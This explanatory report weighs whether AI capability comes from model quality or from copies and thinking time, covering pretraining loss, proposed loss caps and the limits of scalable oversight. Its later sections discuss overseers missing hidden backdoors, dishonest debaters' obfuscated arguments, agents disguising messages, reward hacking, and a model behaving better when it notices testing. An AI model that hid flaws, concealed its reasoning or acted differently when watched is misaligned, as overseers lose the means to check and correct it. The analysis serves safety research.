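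Matching experts' results more efficiently is also different from reaching results that experts can't reach. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months. Claude Fable 5.1 was also less careful about noise than the best experts. It rarely repeated a run, whereas they first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

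TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and its tasks come with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The choice of problem is harder to test because it can't be scored as reliably. Anthropic collected experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between the two research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and estimated that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

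### Finding a shorter plan

Second Thoughts illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far it flies is to add up its infinitely many trips, the first of which is 12 miles and each later one a fifth of the one before. It is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

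Such differences multiply in a large project. If a less able programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes that programmer twice as long, the project takes four times as long. With a third layer of planning, it could take eight times as long.

A fast thinker can finish a long method so quickly that it looks like a short one. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered the fly puzzle immediately. When the questioner said he must know the trick, von Neumann replied that he had simply summed the series. Someone who only timed him would have guessed wrong about his method, so an examiner needs to see the steps.

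A large group can produce short plans too. If one person in 100 notices the easy way to solve the puzzle, a group of 300 has a 95% chance of including someone who does, and the others will recognize a shorter solution when they see it. The length of a finished proof is even weaker evidence, because a group can find a long proof first and then shorten it. A short plan is good evidence of a better mind only if a large group keeps producing long plans even when asked for short ones.

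### Producing ideas that others can use

If a new model succeeds because of an idea, the examiner can give that idea to the old model as a hint. Suppose 10,000 copies of the old model fail to solve a problem, but 300 out of 1,000 succeed when given the hint. The old model evidently lacked only the idea. If the hint doesn't help, the new model must also be better at carrying the idea out.

A crowd can imitate this sign by producing thousands of ideas and keeping the one that works. How well this succeeds depends on how varied the ideas are. Chen (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that strong language models suggest reasonable ideas from a narrower range than human researchers do, and that the two ranges differ systematically. Adding more copies that keep making the same suggestions will rarely produce an idea outside their range.

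A model can also beat experts without any new ideas of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions by how new their methods were. Many adjusted a known recipe or combined several known methods, and some changed one of the methods. None contained a component missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined known methods. So Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is evidence that it chose well among known methods, which is useful but less impressive than invention.

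### Two theorems from autumn 2026

New theorems are a better place to look for inventions, and OpenAI's models proved some remarkable ones in late 2026. One concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many of them expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

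The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the faster method on October 2 and, on November 24, a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For very large n-by-n matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the new exponent, compared with about 5.2 with the exponent from 2024. The November proof supposes that a better method exists. Such a method could compress certain networks repeatedly until they became smaller than another theorem allows.

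Specialists had worked on the question for 57 years, so this looks like success where many attempts had failed. But their record is an imperfect guide to what more workers could do. If most of them believed the answer was 2, few would have tried to prove it was 9/4, and more people with the same belief might not have helped.

The evidence that others can use the ideas is better. By the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof of the October result. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had extended it from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary rules for division. They also showed that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians then noticed a second discovery in the November paper. While proving the main theorem,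 the model had also proved that the work of checking a list for repeated items grows faster than the list's length.

The October proof gave the mathematicians a hint, and they quickly did a good deal with it. This suggests that they had lacked an idea rather than technical skill. Maier leaves judgment of the November argument, which is 111 pages long and relies on other new papers, to experts in the field. A Lean proof can establish that the exponent is right, but people still have to decide how deep or original the ideas are.

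The other theorem concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space that can be continuously stretched into the four-dimensional sphere can also be stretched into it without creasing. OpenAI disproved it on December 4 by constructing spaces that can be stretched into the sphere only with creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers, which also include an argument that there are infinitely many such spaces.

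Human mathematicians supplied more of the ideas in this case. Morrison (2026) reports in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. That proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in work published in a journal in 2022. The other proof uses monopoles and has a version in Lean. The first proof is therefore weak evidence that the model can invent an approach, but decent evidence that it can finish one that specialists had left unfinished. How strong that evidence is depends on how many specialists had tried, which is as hard to find out here as it was for Merton's multiple discoveries.

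The record has too little detail to show whether quality, speed or number produced either theorem. The average October result took so little computing that Leech and colleagues rule out groups of 10,000 agents. But a few of the 372 results could have taken far more computing than the average, which also doesn't cover the papers from November and December. To estimate an exchange rate, an outsider would need to know how many agents worked on each theorem, how much they wrote and how often they had failed. It would help even more to see what thousands of copies of an older model do with the same questions and papers.

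Other mathematical records depend more obviously on the amount of searching. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to build nearly all the others. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by constructing a family of curves with unusually many solutions and screening its members by computer. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024.

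Any number of machines can share the screening, and a promising curve's solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. An AI-assisted search could therefore set a record by screening ten times as many curves in a known family, which only takes more machines, or by using a better family, which might be a sign of a better mind. The rank alone doesn't show which method produced the record.

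### Whether training only stores other people's labour

One objection to all these tests is that a single copy of a model, answering a question in an hour, may still be using the earlier labour of a great many people. It learned from the writing of millions, and computers spent months adjusting its parameters.

This is true, but it supports the numbers view less than it seems to. Human experts also use stored labour. Those in TasteVal had years of education and had just spent hours reading other people's papers. If the old and new models learned from much the same text, that text can't explain why the new one does better. And a mind that became better through a lot of practice is still better. Stockfish's network learned its judgement from millions of searches, but it can now use that judgement without repeating them.

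The objection is much stronger when the model has stored the answer itself. A model that remembers a published proof is like the man who plays chess by copying grandmasters. A new theorem has no published proof to remember, but proving it can still depend on stored ideas, as Morrison's lasagna modules show. Evaluators can control for this by giving the old model's copies the same papers. If the copies still fail, access to the papers isn't enough to explain the new model's success.

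An examiner can also count the computing used to train the new model. Suppose training used as much computing as a billion attempts by the old model, and people then use the new model on a million problems. Each problem's share of the training is 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 extra attempts per problem would have brought the old model up to the same score, training achieved no more than those attempts would have. If even a million extra attempts per problem would not have been enough, training produced something that those attempts couldn't. The result depends heavily on how often people use the model, which is a good reason to report the computing used for training separately.

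### Whether a failed team was only badly organized

A large group of workers may also fail because it is badly managed. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did much better work after they moved to a better platform, and anyone who had judged them before the move would have badly underestimated them.

Without limits, this objection can explain away any result, because someone can always imagine a better arrangement of the workers. In the extreme case, the arrangement could be a rule book that has the workers carry out the better mind's program by hand. A more realistic danger is that a manager supplies the missing idea while dividing up the work. Mathematicians gave the Fermat agents a list of intermediate statements, which provided much of the organization and also contained much of the mathematics.

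The examiner therefore needs a rule about what an organizer may provide. The rule could let organizers decide who does what and how workers share results, but not how to solve the problem. These can be hard to tell apart. Alternatively, the rule could require the old model's copies to organize themselves, so that bad organization counts as one of their limitations. A company that wants to know whether it needs the new model would learn more from the first rule, because it can give the old model human managers. Someone comparing the minds might prefer the second rule.

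A hint can help show why a team failed. If the team succeeds with the same organization after someone tells it the key idea, that organization was good enough for the rest of the work. The team might still have needed a different organization to find the idea, such as sending groups of agents in different directions, as OpenAI's staff did with the Navier–Stokes agents.

A few failed arrangements, like a few failed attempts at a proof, show very little. If an examiner picks ten at random from the arrangements a good manager might think of, and all ten fail, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about a quarter of all such arrangements would work.

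## Prediction error as a measure of a model apart from its copies

Running more copies of a model, or organizing them better, can't change its pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's average error when it predicts text that its developers kept out of the training, measured before reinforcement learning and other later stages. If this loss reliably tracked capability, developers could compare two models without testing one against a crowd of copies of the other.

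### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. We do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

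Here T is the number of tokens to predict, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.61. Perplexity is e raised to this power, or about 13.6, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. The loss can't fall to zero on ordinary text, because nobody can tell from "I really like" what the writer likes.

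A good predictor is also a good compressor because it can give short codes to the tokens it expects. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) gives the minimum code length for a token with probability p as −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.69 nats per token therefore means a computer could store the text in about one bit per token.

Predicting text sometimes takes real ability. A model that hasn't memorized the answer can predict what follows "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply. But most tokens are easier to predict, and the loss averages over all of them. If a new ability matters for one token in a thousand and raises its probability from 1% to 90%, the loss falls by only 0.0045. So a small fall in loss can come from a large gain in ability or from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

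A lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. Suppose two models answer the same two questions, each time choosing the more probable of two possible answers. The first model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, so it gets the second question wrong, and its average loss is 0.45. The second model gives both right answers a probability of 0.55, so it gets both questions right, but its average loss is higher, at 0.60.

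### Averaging copies and averaging different models

A thousand copies of a model all give the next token the same probability, so averaging their predictions doesn't change the loss, whereas pass@k rises with the number of attempts. Thinking time doesn't affect the loss either, because the model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning. The loss therefore reflects something about a single model, separate from its speed and the number of copies.

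Averaging the predictions of different models can lower the loss. If one model gives the true next word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, their losses on that word are 0.69 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.50. The average of their probabilities is 0.3, which has a loss of 1.20. This is lower than the models' mean loss but higher than the first model's loss.

If the models have different strengths, their average can have a lower loss than either. Suppose the first model gives the next word 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5, the reverse of before. Each model now has a mean loss of 1.50 over the two words, while the average still has a loss of 1.20. But an average can never give a word a higher probability than the highest any of the models gives it, so if every model gives a word almost no chance, the average does too. In this example, no way of averaging can bring the loss below 0.69.

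In 2025, Konwoo Kim and other researchers at Stanford University tested how much averaging predictions could reduce loss, using small models and a deliberately limited amount of training text. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimated that such a group could reach a lower loss than a single model of any size trained on that text. They also trained one much smaller model to imitate the group, and it kept most of the improvement, another small example of Bostrom's indirect reach. The gain may be smaller for a developer with plenty of text.

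### OpenAI's figures

Developers rarely publish their models' losses, because the figures help competitors judge their progress. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a series of them going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He sees progress in compression as the main way that surprising new abilities appear.

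OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore compress the same code into about 16% fewer bits than GPT-4o could. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, though he doesn't know what they will be, at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the typical next token a probability of about one half.

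*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use loss to learn what a model can do. A thermometer is useful even to someone who doesn't know why water boils at 100 degrees, but it would be less useful if people learned each new substance's boiling point only after it had boiled.

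Improvement sped up sharply in 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to 13 models in OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. By these lines, the loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

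Thirteen models are too few to determine the lines very precisely. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Newer models train on more code, for instance, so they might improve at predicting code without improving as much at other things. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the earlier figures allow for this.

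Even if the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved an old problem, applied two years of ideas at once, and then used computing power it couldn't use before. That would produce a steep fall for a while without showing that it will last.

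Anthropic's losses fit this explanation fairly well. They also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because they had fallen more steadily before.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

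His evidence comes from models with nearly equal losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's charts. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
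| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

The Claude losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly because the companies used different data and divided text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each need 100 units of code length to store a passage, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Researchers can correct for the difference in tokens by dividing the total code length by the length of the text instead of the number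 of tokens.

These examples show that loss isn't a complete measure of ability, but they don't show that all of the difference is quality. GPT-4o answers almost immediately, while o1 and o3 write out long reasoning first, so some of their lead comes from doing more thinking on each problem. It's hard to say how much, because GPT-4o would probably make poor use of the extra time. How hard a problem a single mind can solve depends partly on how well it uses time, which loss doesn't measure.

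On December 5, three METR researchers proposed a similar explanation for why METR's and Epoch AI's indexes of AI capabilities kept rising at much the same rate when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. They suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use additional tokens. Progress in using tokens could have raised test scores before 2026, while the loss hardly moved, and better pretraining could have raised them afterwards. They presented this as a possible explanation in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than usual. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz similarly infers that nearly all of the company's progress in those years must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

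Pachocki could accept all of this and still be right about surprising abilities. Reinforcement learning might mostly make models more reliable at what pretraining already made possible, as Yue and colleagues found with much smaller models. If so, GPT-4o and o3 have similar potential, and o3 realizes more of it. But a developer can achieve a lot by realizing existing potential, and 22 points is more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's best unreleased model in November.

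### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

Pairs of models chosen to make a point can exaggerate how much loss leaves out. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the typical effect using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured how well each one's base model predicted text from after its training, correcting for differences in tokens, and fitted the equation

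capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The number c is the yearly rise in score for models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the estimate hardly depended on whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or a mixture. That makes Ord's worry about code less pressing, at least for these models. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, but it stayed within the margin of error.

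The 6.9 points include anything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Ivanov's estimate therefore doesn't distinguish a better model from one that spends longer on each question. The estimate may also be too low for the leading companies. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points at the same loss, a rate of about 16 a year. But companies were first training models to reason at length during that period, and such a large gain may be hard to repeat.

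If the estimate applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would move people and computing from pretraining to other work. But reinforcement learning on the same base model might bring smaller and smaller gains. We can't tell from the 19 models which effect would be larger, since none of their developers was working under a cap.

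### Proposals to limit how intelligent AI becomes

Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. A limit based on loss has some practical advantages. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, it remains useful when models get every test question right, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

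Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

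Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but they didn't propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. A limit defined relative to human performance is also hard to express as a loss. Programmers don't write code by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so a loss of 0.7 has no obvious human equivalent.

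On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development instead. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This limits how quickly a better model can help build the next one, without limiting how good models can be.

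Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a cap on loss. They could make the figure look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick is to have a model put 11% of its probability on a meaningless token, then ignore that token in use. This would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from 0.761 to about 0.878, close to GPT-4.5's, without changing its answers. An auditor would catch that trick, but Kaplan lists changes that are harder to object to, such as adjusting how training ends or adding other training goals. Making a model look worse on capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or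 lie about it.

Kaplan also thinks a cap would push developers toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. As evidence, he compares how often four recent Claude models misbehaved in automated audits. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model. Kaplan rightly treats this as preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

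### Capping quality while number and thinking time stay free

Even if nobody evaded it, a cap would apply only to each model's predictions. A developer could still run more copies and let each think for longer, so the cap's effect depends on how well extra copies and thinking time make up for lower quality. The cap would prevent models from doing a task if the quality view is right about that task, but would make the task more expensive if the numbers view is right.

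Suppose a forbidden model would solve a problem half the time, while the best permitted one succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect verifier, the cap means making several hundred times as many attempts, an expense that falls as computing gets cheaper. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra attempts may never make up the difference.

A cap would therefore restrict AI least in work where success is easy to recognize, such as proving theorems or hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. It would restrict AI more in work such as long-term planning or choosing research problems, where nobody can quickly pick the best of a thousand proposals. The weaker restriction on hacking is a drawback for a safety measure, because hacking is one of the more dangerous abilities.

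In experiments by Lee and colleagues, nine copies of a small model matched one run of a larger one. These results suggest how a cap might work between these extremes. A rule that allowed only the smaller model would have made little difference to a developer who would otherwise have run the larger one once, but it would still have lowered the best result a developer could get with nine copies.

Combining different models also creates a loophole in a rule that limits how low a model's loss can be. If two models with different strengths are each exactly at the limit, the average of their predictions can have a loss below it. To close the loophole, the rule would have to apply to the whole system that produces an answer. Even then, agents that exchange messages don't combine their probabilities into one prediction, so there may be no single loss for the rule to limit.

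Permitted models could also keep doing AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train models. Many capped copies might help them do so, and the first model after the cap rose could then be a much bigger step than it would otherwise have been. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and preferred limits on computing or delays before companies use new models.

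A limit on all of a company's computing would cover copies and thinking time as well as training. A limit on each training run would cover much less. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold, because better methods now account for most of the growth in ability. The developer would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, so a limit would have to restrict its total computing.

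## What the answer means for checking AI work

If a limit depends on whether people can still monitor AI, it matters how hard AI work is to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The capacity for oversight includes both expertise and human labour. On the numbers view, labour will run short, because a person could follow each piece of AI work but there will be too many pieces to check. On the quality view, the shortage will be of expertise, since a checker may read every piece and still miss the flaw.

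### Reading a sample and missing the flaw

AI agents can produce more text than one person could read in a lifetime. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, on the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to finish.

A checker can read a random sample instead. If the sample is 10% of the pieces and only one piece is flawed, the checker has a 10% chance of catching it. If 22 pieces are flawed, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. So sampling is a good way to discover a common problem, but to have a 90% chance of catching a single flawed piece, the checker has to read 90% of the work.

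This assumes that the checker recognizes every flaw. If the checker reads a share s of the work and has a chance d of recognizing each flaw they read, the chance of catching at least one of m flawed pieces is about 1 − (1 − sd)ᵐ.

| Share of the work read | Chance of recognizing a flaw | Chance of catching at least one of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 1% | 20% |
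| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first two checkers do equally well, but the first needs colleagues to read the other 90% of the work, while colleagues help the second only if they notice flaws that the second misses. No number of people like the last checker would catch anything.

A developer can find out which kind of help its checkers need by planting flaws and counting how many they miss in work they have read. But the developer can plant only flaws it can think of, and a more intelligent AI's mistakes may be harder to see.

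### Splitting a judgement into small ones

If people could split any hard judgement into easy ones, they could check a better mind's work with enough workers. Researchers call this idea factored cognition. Each worker gets a small task they can understand without knowing the whole problem. Ought, a research organization, tested the idea on people.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a program to solve. Each volunteer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for another who hadn't seen the problem. The website checked the answers.

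The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. But the time was spread unevenly, and 15 problems had at most five players. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code remained at the end, probably because it was too hard to find in ten minutes.

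One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and needing the whole turn to read them. The same player made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. If catching up takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn, five players are needed to do ten minutes of new work. If it takes all ten minutes, no number of players can finish, even though any one of them might have solved the problem in an hour.

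The players had little practice at dividing up problems, and Goldhaber and Evans didn't carefully compare them with people working alone, so the result is weak evidence against factored cognition in general. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did much better at similar work, using a shared tree of precise statements instead of ten pages of notes.

Ought also tried splitting up the checking. Evans introduced the experiment as a study of what groups can do when each person has minimal context. Participants judged arguments one step at a time. They exposed some arguments for false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even when an argument had five steps or fewer. This is more worrying than the relay, because splitting a large judgement into small ones doesn't help much if people can't agree on the small ones.

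### Amplification and debate

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a training method called amplification on factored cognition. A person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to several copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and the person uses copies of it in the next round.

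Suppose the first assistant imitates one person who works for ten minutes, and each person can use ten assistants. After six rounds, the newest assistant imitates a tree of about 1.1 million people. Together they would do more than 90 years of full-time work, although none of them works for longer than ten minutes. A commenter on *Solving math problems by relay* explained that it is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than in ten years. Supporters also hope that all the messages within the tree will be in plain English, so that an operator can read them.

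Amplification assumes a strong form of the numbers view, namely that enough short pieces of ordinary thinking can match whatever a differently trained model could do. If they can't, developers will have a strong incentive to train that model.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person who may know much less than either decides who won. Unlike a team of agents who discuss a problem and revise their answers, these debaters compete, and training rewards the winner.

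A debate can save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. A full check would cover a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest of the ten claims at each level, so the judge follows one path down to a single small claim.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only quick problems could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. In a small experiment, they also had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. This is encouraging, but a debater can easily see which pixels matter, whereas in a difficult argument the opponent may not know which claim is weak.

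### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which every step looks sound but at least one is wrong, and neither debater can find the error. The dishonest debater can make such an argument without knowing where the error is.

Suppose a debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of the ten claims is false. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. If the opponent can't find them, they have a one in ten chance of challenging the right range. The first debater then splits the challenged range into ten more. After three rounds, the opponent has only a one in a thousand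 chance of having chosen the right range every time.

In this case, the opponent could win by showing the judge the quick test, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot accept a reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any long argument, even a correct one.

Obfuscated arguments make the difference between volume and difficulty less clear. Any clerk can check one possible factor by division, so enough clerks would eventually find the flaw. But a 300-digit range contains far more possible factors than there are atoms in the observable universe. Splitting up the work makes each check easy but leaves more checks than any practical number of clerks could do.

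*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits the problem into parts and answers each one. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each answer is right. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose one step in 100 is wrong and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover can't gain by challenging any of these estimates without knowing where the error is. The judge can see that the argument needs all 100 steps and probably contains a mistake. The estimates only need to be accurate enough that the prover can't tell them from the truth with a practical amount of computing.

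The method protects an honest debater only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. This excludes many honest arguments. A correct chain of 100 steps fails if the estimator can't rule out a 1% chance of error in each step, so an honest prover needs an argument with enough separate support that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have arguments like that.

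### Overseers who are further behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how an overseer's chances depend on the gap in ability. It treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave models an Elo rating for each of four games. In Backdoor Code, for example, one side hides a weakness in a program and the other looks for it. A model's rating for a game rose with its general ability, except among models too weak to play properly and among those so strong that further ability made no difference.

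When the system was 400 Elo points above the overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the other games, which suggests that the form of oversight matters a lot. But Debate still failed almost half the time, so it is a poor safeguard against a system that needs to succeed only once.

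These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check a still stronger one. Such a chain doesn't always help. By the Elo formula, an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to 6%, because the overseer wins each step 24% of the time and must win both.

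A chain can help if the game favours the overseer, as it might if hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. Suppose this advantage is worth 400 points. One step of 400 points then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps of 200 succeed 58% of the time, and four steps of 100 succeed 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps for each game in a similar way.

More overseers might also help. If each has a 10% chance of finding a backdoor and their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 overseers will find it. But if each also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe programs, at least one of the 22 will object to 68% of safe programs. Someone then has to decide which objections are right, and that may require the ability the overseers lacked. If the overseers are copies of one model, they probably also share blind spots.

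### Thinking that leaves no record

Workers in a team have to pass messages, which a checker can read, but a single mind doesn't need to send any. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, which would take one person nearly four working years to read at ten seconds each, or a staff of 50 a few weeks. Agents could disguise what they mean, but the disguise would have to fool every reader.

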